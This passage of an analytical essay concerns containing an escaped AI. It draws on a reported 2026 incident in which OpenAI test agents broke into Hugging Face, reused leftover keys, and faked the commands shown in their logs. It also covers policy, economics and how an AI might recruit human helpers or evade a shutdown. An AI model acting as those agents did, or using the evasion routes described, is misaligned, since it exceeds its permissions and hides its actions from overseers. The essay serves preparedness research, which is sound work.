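OpenAI took six days after the reported shutdown to find the remaining checkpoint, even though it owned the computers, could inspect them without a court order and had outside experts helping. Someone trying to eradicate an AI from thousands of strangers' machines would have none of these advantages.

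Files that agents leave behind can also restart an incident. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys and code from the earlier attack in a storage area that anyone on the network could read. They used these to regain administrator access. No one had yet tried shutting down one model, but doing so would not have removed the keys.

OpenAI stopped some of its training after the incident, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

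The new rule would have saved about five hours on 19 July. It is less clear whether it would have helped on 27 June, when responders correctly found the source of the activity but misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But the company improved these monitors by studying this incident, so they may work less well against agents that behave differently.

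### What the outside investigators could check

Most of what the public knows about the response comes from the two companies. OpenAI also invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

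The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and how well OpenAI had investigated and repaired it, so they did not check the account of the alerts or the clean-up. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says it removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

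The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. Most of the roughly 1,300 records of the agents' work were far too long to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. METR found it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators saw no case of it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

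The records were not entirely reliable either. In more than 7% of them, an agent had run one command but made it look as if it had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. But responders to a larger outbreak would also need AI to read the evidence, possibly while other copies were altering it.

### Whether the agents had "gone rogue"

Many news reports described the models as rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski find this unhelpful because it draws attention away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. In their view, the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complicated ways through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced any limits. They add that regulators focus on the terms of public release, while this failure happened inside a company before any release.

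OpenAI's findings support much of this. For 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and some may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products made the agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure.

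Besides poor isolation, the agents' choices and training also played a part. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and refused. One had similar doubts but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Training had also rewarded some of the main model's attempts to get around restrictions. Better isolation would have prevented an agent from attacking whether or not it was willing to, so Woodward and Rogoyski's explanation is more useful for containment. The agents' choices would matter more after a full escape, when the developer could no longer confine them.

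### Which conditions still hold

| Outbreak | Scale | Who acted | What worked | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Fewer than 3,000 of 60,000 computers | University programmers | Repairs shared by email and telephone | Experts who knew one another, and a worm with a fixed set of attacks |
| Conficker, from 2008 | Several million computers | Security companies and some 110 registries | Blocking up to 50,000 domain names a day | A formula that revealed the names in advance |
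| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers | One researcher, then many others | Registering one domain | A check in the worm's code, and an existing update |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | About 700 agents in the attack | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Removing the intruder, then shutting down the models | Agents that ran on their developer's computers |

Fixed code is the condition least likely to hold for an AI that adapts. Researchers could learn from a captured copy of each worm what all the other copies would do until a person released a new version. A captured AI model reveals much less, since its weights contain no list of its next moves. Responders might learn more from its messages and notes. The agents of July 2026 wrote much of their reasoning and planning in readable English, and Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But an AI that was hiding from people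 could encrypt or delete its notes.

Attackers' mistakes helped responders in three of the four cases. The Morris worm overloaded its hosts, WannaCry's makers left a way to stop it, and OpenAI's agents crashed the service they depended on. An escaped AI will probably make mistakes too, particularly if hundreds of copies interfere with one another. Responders can watch for overloaded machines, but they cannot count on an error as useful as WannaCry's. A copy that learns what gave the others away can avoid the same mistake.

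Personal trust still matters, although the world now has many emergency teams like the one at Carnegie Mellon. In July 2026, two companies solved the puzzle by talking to each other. An AI could join such conversations under a false name, so responders would need to agree in advance, preferably in person, on a way to recognise one another.

The developer ended the July incident by switching off its own machines, but a developer can't do that once the AI is running elsewhere. The closest substitute is the small number of companies that own most of the world's AI computing power. They could help contain an escaped AI as the registries helped contain Conficker, and there are far fewer of them to persuade. This approach suits an AI that needs a data centre fairly well, but it doesn't work for one that fits on a gaming computer, and models that small are improving every few months.

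Emergency teams, automatic updates and the registries' experience with Conficker all outlasted the outbreaks that led to them, and they make a repeat of 1988 or 2017 less likely. But people built these defences against earlier attacks. Blocking domain names worked against a botnet that needed them to receive orders, but it would do little against an AI that had saved the numerical addresses of its copies. A containment plan that relies on a few cloud companies could also become outdated, so whoever writes it should set a date for checking whether capable models still need those companies' machines.

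## Getting companies and governments to act together

OpenAI could end the July 2026 incident alone because it owned the machines. Cloud companies, network operators and governments would each have to help contain an AI if copies of it were running on other people's computers, often at their own expense. Economists have studied this kind of cooperation for decades, and their findings are more encouraging than one might expect.

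### When the participant who does least sets the result

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways people's efforts can combine. Sometimes they add up, like donations to a charity. In a best-shot task only the largest effort counts, so if ten laboratories look for a vaccine, one success is enough. In a weakest-link task the smallest effort determines the result, so a sea wall that ten farmers maintain protects them only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

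Hirshleifer argued that people should shirk less in weakest-link tasks than in the other two kinds. A farmer who neglects one stretch of the wall floods his own land too, and his neighbours can't make up for it by working harder elsewhere. Hirshleifer thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, using experiments where people contributed one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it.

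The argument works only if the participants expect one another to do their part. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied Hirshleifer's model to computer security and showed that a group can settle at many levels of effort, including none. If everyone else does nothing, a careful company wastes its money. If the participants' costs differ, the one with the least to gain per dollar spent sets the level of effort for everyone.

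Suppose ten companies would each gain $100 million if containment succeeded, and the chance of success is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the effort of the company that does least. A unit of effort costs nine of the companies $10 million and the tenth, which has old equipment, $50 million. The tenth company adds effort only while its own gain exceeds its cost, so it stops where 100e⁻ˣ = 50, which gives a 50% chance of success. The other nine would each prefer enough effort for a 90% chance, but exceeding the tenth company's level doesn't improve the odds. If all ten chose the level that was best for the group, they would add effort until the total gain from more of it no longer exceeded the total cost, where 1,000e⁻ˣ = 140, and the chance of success would be 86%.

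Adding participants makes this worse, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with very high costs.

### How smallpox nearly survived

Barrett (2007) used the same three categories in *Why cooperate?* for tasks that countries share, and described weakest-link tasks as those that depend on the states that contribute the least. Eradicating a disease is the standard example, since one country where it still circulates can reinfect the rest.

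Doctors diagnosed the last natural case of smallpox in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, the campaign cost international donors $98 million and the affected countries $200 million. Every 26 days, the United States, the largest donor, saves as much as it contributed because it no longer pays for smallpox vaccination and treatment.

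In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett put the benefits for the world at more than 400 times the costs and found that the campaign still "very nearly failed". Some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help, and the rich countries that would have gained from helping each hoped that another would pay. Other countries had more urgent problems. *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives the example of Ethiopia, where famine was a much bigger problem than the mild form of smallpox circulating there. Backing from the superpowers helped save the campaign, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of 118 publications about it.

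Smallpox was also a far easier target than an escaped AI would be. It caused a visible rash, it had no animal host, and one vaccine worked everywhere. The WHO could send teams to look for cases and, after a few years without any, conclude that the disease was gone. An AI's weights can sit unused on a disk for years, so a similar period without any sign of the AI wouldn't show that every copy was gone.

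The end of a campaign is also hard because people have less reason to keep cooperating. *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out that as a disease becomes rare, each person has less reason to get vaccinated, while the few who refuse matter more. Similarly, a cloud company in the third month of an emergency would still be paying for checks and losing customers over them, but would hardly ever find a copy of the AI.

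### Two hundred participants, or five

If 200 companies and governments all have to comply with a measure, and each does so with 99% probability independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If a task needs all 200 participants to comply, and each does so independently with 99% probability, it fails 87% of the time, although only two participants hold out on average. For the task to succeed 90% of the time, each participant would have to comply with a probability of about 99.95%.

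These odds also affect whether a participant chooses to comply. Its compliance helps only if the other 199 also comply, which happens 13.5% of the time, so complying is worthwhile only if its benefit from success is at least 7.4 times the burden of complying. If it believed that each of the others would comply with 99.9% probability, the benefit would need to be only 1.2 times the burden. Convincing participants that the others are complying can therefore encourage compliance as much as greatly reducing the burden.

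The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because participants rarely decide independently. They watch one another, and an organiser can follow up with the last few, as the Conficker Working Group did with some 110 registries. But dependence can also reduce participation. If 50 of the 200 participants are companies in one country and its government refuses to take part, all 50 may drop out together.

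Many measures can work without everyone's participation. If the 200 are networks of equal size and the escaped AI has an R0 of 50, more than 98% of them must apply a perfect measure, so at most three can hold out. If each has a 99% chance of complying, the chance of three or fewer holdouts is 86%. For an R0 of 5, the threshold is 80%, and the networks would almost certainly reach it even if each had only a 90% chance of complying. Full compliance matters mainly for eradication and for cases where a single gap lets the AI continue, such as one website still offering its stolen weights for download.

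Five companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. If each is 99% likely to comply, the chance that all five do is about 95%. An emergency plan should begin with them and with the largest network carriers and chip suppliers. Seeking agreement from the smallest participants makes sense only after the large ones have agreed, or if the AI can run on a gaming computer.

### Protecting other people's networks

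Internet operators have long faced this problem with forged addresses. Every data packet carries a sender's IP address, which the sending computer can forge. An attacker can send thousands of servers a short request that seems to come from a victim, and the servers flood the victim with long replies.

A network can easily block packets with forged source addresses. Its operator knows which addresses belong to its customers, so its routers can be set to drop any outgoing packet with a different source address. Internet engineers recommended this in 2000, in a document known as BCP 38, but many networks still don't do it.

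A network that filters takes on work and risk mainly for the benefit of other networks. Its engineers have to keep the lists of addresses up to date, and a mistake cuts off a paying customer, for instance one who buys connections from two providers and sends traffic with one provider's addresses through the other. Even perfect filtering doesn't make the network itself safer, since attackers can still flood it from networks that don't filter. And because an attacker needs only a few of those, each new filter makes little difference until nearly every network has one.

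Hirshleifer's farmers had a better reason to do their share, because the sea reached their own fields too. Containing an escaped AI probably falls between the two cases. A hosting company with a few copies on its servers may suffer no damage for weeks, and the copies may even be paying it.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Governments would face the same conflict between their own interests and everyone's, and they might also not know what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND rehearsed this situation over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Vermeer, who assessed the drastic options for shutting down the internet, was one of the four researchers.

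Each exercise took two hours and needed no preparation. Between 11 and 14 participants played the senior American officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. Of the 50 participants across the exercises, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group came from government.

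In the first half, the participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

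The participants' preferred response depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces to stop China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the spread. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A government can hardly ask China to open its data centres to investigators while sending warships towards it.

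Tracing an attack takes time, so a government may respond before it knows who is responsible. The evidence may also lead to a hijacked server in China whether or not the Chinese government was involved. If Washington mobilised against China in the first week and learned in the second that an escaped AI was responsible, the AI would have had a week to copy itself, and Washington would have lost the goodwill of the partner it most needed.

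Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would help no matter who was to blame. They chose to strengthen the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to set up a back channel to China before any crisis, and to have a faster way to analyse an unfamiliar AI, probably with help from the AI companies.

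In all four exercises, participants tried to shut down infected machines and found that they did not know how. They thought the government was poorly equipped to do it, because it has no list of which systems are where and would need cooperation from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. One group added that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to organise a shutdown.

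Four discussions among Americans cannot show which response would work or how Chinese officials would have reacted. The players also did not have to settle the hardest question themselves, because they were told in the second half that an AI was responsible. Real officials would have to decide how much evidence was enough to conclude that. But the two responses would conflict whatever the details of the scenario, and the conflict would be at least as sharp with real forces and voters.

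A second RAND study looked at what governments and companies had prepared. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found gaps at every stage:

- Governments and developers have no common definition of loss of control and do not agree on the best warning signs.
- Detection relies mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders.
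- Nobody has set a clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- Firewalls and malware scanners may not be enough to contain an AI, particularly if it gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

The lack of an agreed threshold for declaring an emergency may be the most harmful of these gaps, because companies that agree in principle to act together can still each wait for another to declare one. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert on 27 June 2026 and judged that it did not justify stopping the test. If several companies were involved, each would make its own judgement, and the least cautious company could decide the outcome.

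### Who may order a shutdown

No American law was written for an escaped AI, so a president would have to rely on older powers. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations in a national emergency, but closing wire communication facilities requires a war or the threat of one. No court has decided whether an escaped AI could count as such a threat, or whether a data centre is a communication facility. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions, and was the basis for the proposed identity checks on cloud customers. It applies only to threats that come at least in substantial part from abroad, so it may not cover an AI from a Californian laboratory. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, can issue binding emergency directives to civilian federal agencies but can generally only advise private companies.

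In the first days, the companies would probably do most of what a president asked, even without an order. Legal authority matters for companies that refuse, and for those that want to comply but fear their customers would sue.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable while preserving the model's weights and records. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. Ignoring an order could cost the company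 up to $20 million a day.

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. It requires these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop their models.

That ability is of little use after a full escape. The bill gives the Secretary no clear power over a small hosting company that unknowingly rents machines to a stolen copy. Many open-weight models probably cost too little to qualify. Semafor notes that a capable model might anticipate a shutdown and copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch.

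Another gap in the bill is that it excludes incidents that occur within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test. A government lawyer could argue that it stopped being a test when the agents got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The drafters can't have had this case in mind, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a reaction to the break-in.

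The EU's AI Act has a similar limit. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and a recall does not affect a copy on a hacked server. The 27 member states hold most of the power over networks and data centres, so a European shutdown would need many separate orders.

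### Reporting deadlines against doubling times

A government cannot order a response to an escape until it knows about it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the largest developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including those in which a model copies out its own weights.

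The table shows how many times larger an outbreak would be at each deadline than when the company learned of it. The middle column uses the rough doubling time of the worm that Guan and colleagues tested in their laboratory network.

| Deadline | Doubling every day | Doubling every 30 hours | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| 72 hours | 8 times | 5.3 times | 1.3 times |
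| 5 days | 32 times | 16 times | 1.6 times |
| 15 days | 32,768 times | 4,096 times | 4.4 times |

New York's deadline would be tolerable for all but the fastest of these outbreaks. California's ordinary deadline is short enough only for the slowest. Under it, a company could lawfully let an outbreak grow from ten copies to 40,000 before telling anybody. An AI that doubled every hour would make all four deadlines useless. Even 24 hours would allow 24 doublings, a factor of nearly 17 million, though the AI would run out of suitable machines before growing that much.

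These laws exist mainly to help officials learn from incidents and hold companies to account, and a thorough report takes days to write. An emergency needs a much shorter and earlier warning, perhaps a phone call within the hour to say what has escaped and how to recognise it. The written report can follow.

Every deadline also starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI did not make the connection between its own agents and Hugging Face until 20 July, more than three weeks after the first alert. A shorter deadline would have made no difference during those weeks, and it gives companies a slight reason to investigate less eagerly. Somani and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, which would help when employees recognise an incident before their managers do.

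### The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out the dispute over chip exports. Within a week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

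The channel is close to what RAND's participants wanted, but much about it is undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The same confusion divided the responses in RAND's exercises.

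Neither the US nor China has promised to shut anything down, and some proposals would not require them to. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel for technical information only. It would cover shared dangers, such as loss of control and theft by third parties, but not hostile acts by one country against the other, which the two would handle elsewhere. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also prefer modest exchanges to anything resembling an arms-control treaty. Drawing on a Geneva meeting that stalled in 2024, they advise both countries to send technical experts along with senior officials.

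A channel without obligations can still be useful during the first week, when a government is deciding whom to blame. If Beijing called to say that one of its companies had lost control of a model, and supplied a fingerprint of the weights, American investigators could check that within hours. But a government planning an attack could make the same call. Technical evidence that the other side can verify is therefore worth much more than assurances, though some of it would reveal secrets about the caller's best models.

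### Reasons to hold out

Even a company that wants an escaped AI stopped may prefer that others act. Suppose a cloud provider receives a warning that has a 10% chance of being right. Disconnecting the suspected customers would cost it $5 million. If the warning is right and the provider does nothing, the AI will cause $200 million of damage, of which only $4 million falls on the provider. Disconnecting would therefore save society an expected $20 million, but the provider would spend $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $400,000.

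Liability can widen or narrow this difference. The provider's cost rises above $5 million if wrongly disconnected customers can sue, but ignoring the warning also becomes expensive if the AI's victims can sue. A developer that promptly reports an escape also risks giving evidence to everyone who later sues it. The AI Kill Switch Act would reduce this risk by exempting reports from freedom-of-information laws, but a court could still demand them.

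False alarms also make companies less willing to cooperate. If nine in ten warnings are wrong, a provider that obeyed the first few at a cost of $5 million each will scrutinize the next one more closely, and so will its customers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the question of what happens to businesses that depend on a model when the government orders it shut down.

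Rivalry gives companies and states a reason to wait for others to act first. A company that suspends its best model for two weeks may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. States also fear military threats. RAND's participants worried that other countries would take advantage of the United States while it was busy with an outbreak, and asked for ways to deter them. A government with that worry will be reluctant to disconnect its armed forces or let foreign inspectors near its data centres.

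A country may decide not to take part. It might lack engineers, distrust the evidence or want the business that other countries turn away. It might also hope to capture a copy of a leading model and learn from it. Even a country that isn't hostile could become a safe haven for an escaped AI, and one safe haven is enough to prevent eradication.

*Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* distinguishes two situations. In one, each country will eliminate a disease if it is sure that all the others will, so it needs reassurance. In the other, the last country gains too little from joining even after everyone else has, so the rest have to pay or penalise it. Escaped AI could easily produce both situations at once. The large AI powers would mostly need reassurance about one another, while a small country with few computers and cheap electricity might need a payment.

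### Agreements, payments and penalties

Before an emergency, participants could agree on what evidence triggers which step, who declares the emergency, and which no-regret measures begin automatically. In Varian's model, participants who act one after another and can see what the others have done reach the best of the possible outcomes, because nobody fears being the only one to make an effort. A few large cloud companies could therefore help a lot by publicly committing first, in a form that the others can check.

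The most ambitious proposal for an advance agreement is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The agreement is meant to prevent such an AI, but it would also help contain an escaped one, because members would locate AI chips, monitor their use and hold inspections. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to attract nearly all other states with security guarantees and access to computing, and to use economic sanctions where that fails. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist. An agreement limited to emergencies would require far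 less of its members and might be easier to reach.

Payments can help persuade the participants who have the most to lose. In the example of the ten companies, raising the chance of success from 50% to 86% would leave the tenth company about $28 million worse off and each of the other nine about $23 million better off. If the nine each paid the tenth $4 million, all ten would gain. A government fund could similarly compensate companies that obey a shutdown order in good faith. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such fund.

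Compensation has to come with conditions, though. Varian shows that strict liability, which makes a participant pay the others for the damage even if it was careful, generally fails to produce enough effort in a weakest-link task. Those who expect full compensation have no reason to protect themselves, and their neglect makes the whole group's effort fail. A negligence rule works better, because a court or regulator sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it have to pay. For cloud providers, the standard might be to act on a verified warning within an hour and to have tested the procedure that year. A provider that met it would be protected from lawsuits by disconnected customers or the AI's victims.

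For countries that still refuse, the best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, says that once enough countries had signed, the treaty restricted trade with those that hadn't, so staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by contrast, bound only the 38 wealthiest countries, and more than 150 others could benefit without doing anything. Anomaly adds that Montreal also had an easier problem to solve, because there were cheap substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals but not for fossil fuels. A containment measure that slows a country's internet for two days is more like replacing those chemicals, and one that isolates the country for three months is more like cutting fossil fuel use.

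Networks can penalize a holdout by refusing its traffic. Unlike most sanctions, this also helps contain the AI directly, because it makes it harder for copies in the safe haven to reach anyone else. The penalty has little effect if only a tenth of the world's networks take part, but if nearly all do, the holdout loses most of the business it stayed out to protect. However, the holdout's own responders also lose their connection, and an AI may still get out through a satellite link or a third country that trades with both sides.

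### Rehearsing together

Untested plans tend to fail on small details, such as a telephone number that no longer works or an official who lacks the authority everyone assumed. The British health service had not tested its plan when WannaCry struck, and nobody was sure who was in charge. Somani and colleagues want AI developers to hold regular exercises. A basic exercise in RAND's format can take a dozen people two hours.

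A more useful drill would include the cloud companies, one or two telecom carriers and the officials who would sign the orders. They would carry out one harmless step for real, such as suspending a marked test account at every provider. The channel between Washington and Beijing would also benefit from practice. Logogram recommends regular exchanges outside emergencies, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking. The people on the line would then know one another and the procedure before an emergency.

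Drills would also measure the time from the first warning until the last large provider has acted, which no planner currently knows. If that took ten hours, an AI that doubled its number of copies every hour would end up with about a thousand times as many as when the warning came. If practice cut the time to three hours, it would have eight times as many.

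## Getting the public to withhold help

Drills can prepare companies and officials, but an escaped AI could also turn to people whom no plan covers. Someone with a good gaming computer could host a copy of the AI even if every cloud provider had refused to. The AI might seek five kinds of help, some of which require much longer cooperation than others.

| Help | Example | How long the helper must cooperate |
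|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Leaving a model running on a home computer | Weeks or months |
| Identity | Opening a cloud account and passing its checks | Under an hour, plus any repeat checks |
| Money | Passing a payment through a personal bank account | Minutes |
| Errands | Carrying a USB drive into an isolated site | Up to a day |
| Silence | Noticing a copy and not reporting it | As long as the copy runs |

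Silence may be the easiest to get. A technician who finds a strange program might say nothing for fear of being blamed for it.

### A thousand helpers

If only one person in 100,000 would knowingly help an escaped AI, a country of 100 million would still have 1,000 helpers. If a tenth of them own a computer that can run a capable model, the AI would have 100 hosts that no cloud provider can switch off.

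Helpers this rare hardly affect a measure that tolerates a few gaps, but a single hobbyist who keeps the weights on a disk until the emergency ends can prevent people from eradicating the AI. Even if a campaign dissuaded nine in ten helpers, 100 would remain.

The AI still has to find these people. If it contacted strangers at random, it would need about 100,000 messages to find one helper. If 1% of the others reported the approach, that would produce about 1,000 reports per helper, and investigators could trace some of the messages. A public campaign can therefore be useful even if it dissuades no potential helpers, because it makes recruiting them riskier. The AI would do better to let helpers come to it, for example through job advertisements.

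Requiring two people to approve a restart, as Gruetzemacher proposes for power stations, also guards against people who would willingly help the AI. If each person has a one in 100,000 chance of being willing, the chance that both are is one in ten billion. This assumes they decide independently, but colleagues may share views or believe the same forged order.

### Helpers for hire

People may also help for money without knowing whom they are helping. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for online and physical tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of its listings that month. Ninety-nine came through the site's interfaces for software, though a human may have been behind some of them. The median pay was $25 per worker, and some listings sought fraudulent accounts or a person to impersonate someone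 else. The site labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including every one that had used a software interface, so workers could not tell whether a human or an AI was hiring them.

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) audited 779 listings and found that, by the end of May, nearly half of the tasks required someone to act in the physical world. About a quarter required workers to use or verify an outside account. The market was still small, with a single listing on one rival site and none on another. Requesters had cancelled more than half of the audited listings, so these figures show what they asked for, not how much work people completed.

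However, the 303 listings in February had drawn 50,953 applications, and in December RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles. At $25 each, 1,000 errands would cost an AI $25,000. The AI could also divide a suspicious job into innocent-looking parts, hiring one person to buy a computer, another to receive it and a third to plug it in. The estimate of one helper in 100,000 covers only people who would knowingly help, and far more people would carry a parcel for $25.

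The job sites could stop some of this. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after seeing the listings, and the rules would probably do worse against an AI that reworded its advertisements.

### Persuasion by conversation

AI models now persuade people better than expert humans do, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political.

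The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table includes a later experiment with professional canvassers.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
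| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Having the AI coach the debaters it had beaten did not close the gap. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits, compared with 12 under them. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could rarely tell which were false. A messaging service could therefore weaken an AI recruiter by limiting how much a new account can write, although the AI could hold thousands of slow conversations at once.

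The AI also got people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. But hiding an escaped AI would be a much bigger step than giving pence to a respected charity.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading would hardly matter if an escaped AI needed someone to run an errand the same afternoon. Someone hosting a copy of it for months might have second thoughts, although the AI could keep talking to them.

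Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21.

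The chatbot's main difficulty was finding chances to raise the subject. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the subject come up, even though the researchers had added features to encourage economic topics. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances were no more persuaded. Users also noticed something, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased and saying they were less inclined to keep using it. The instructions were deliberately restrained. A bolder attempt might have persuaded more people, but more users would probably have noticed.

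An escaped AI that took over a popular chatbot would therefore struggle to persuade a whole population without being noticed. Recruiting helpers is different, because the AI needs only a few people and can ask them openly. Neither experiment asked anyone to break a law or keep a secret, and average results are a poor guide to the rare person who would go much further.

In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion on the chatbot app Replika that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it encouraged him. He later entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), the judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason he did so. Chail had a mental illness, and the chatbot had no plan of its own.

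### Attachment to a model

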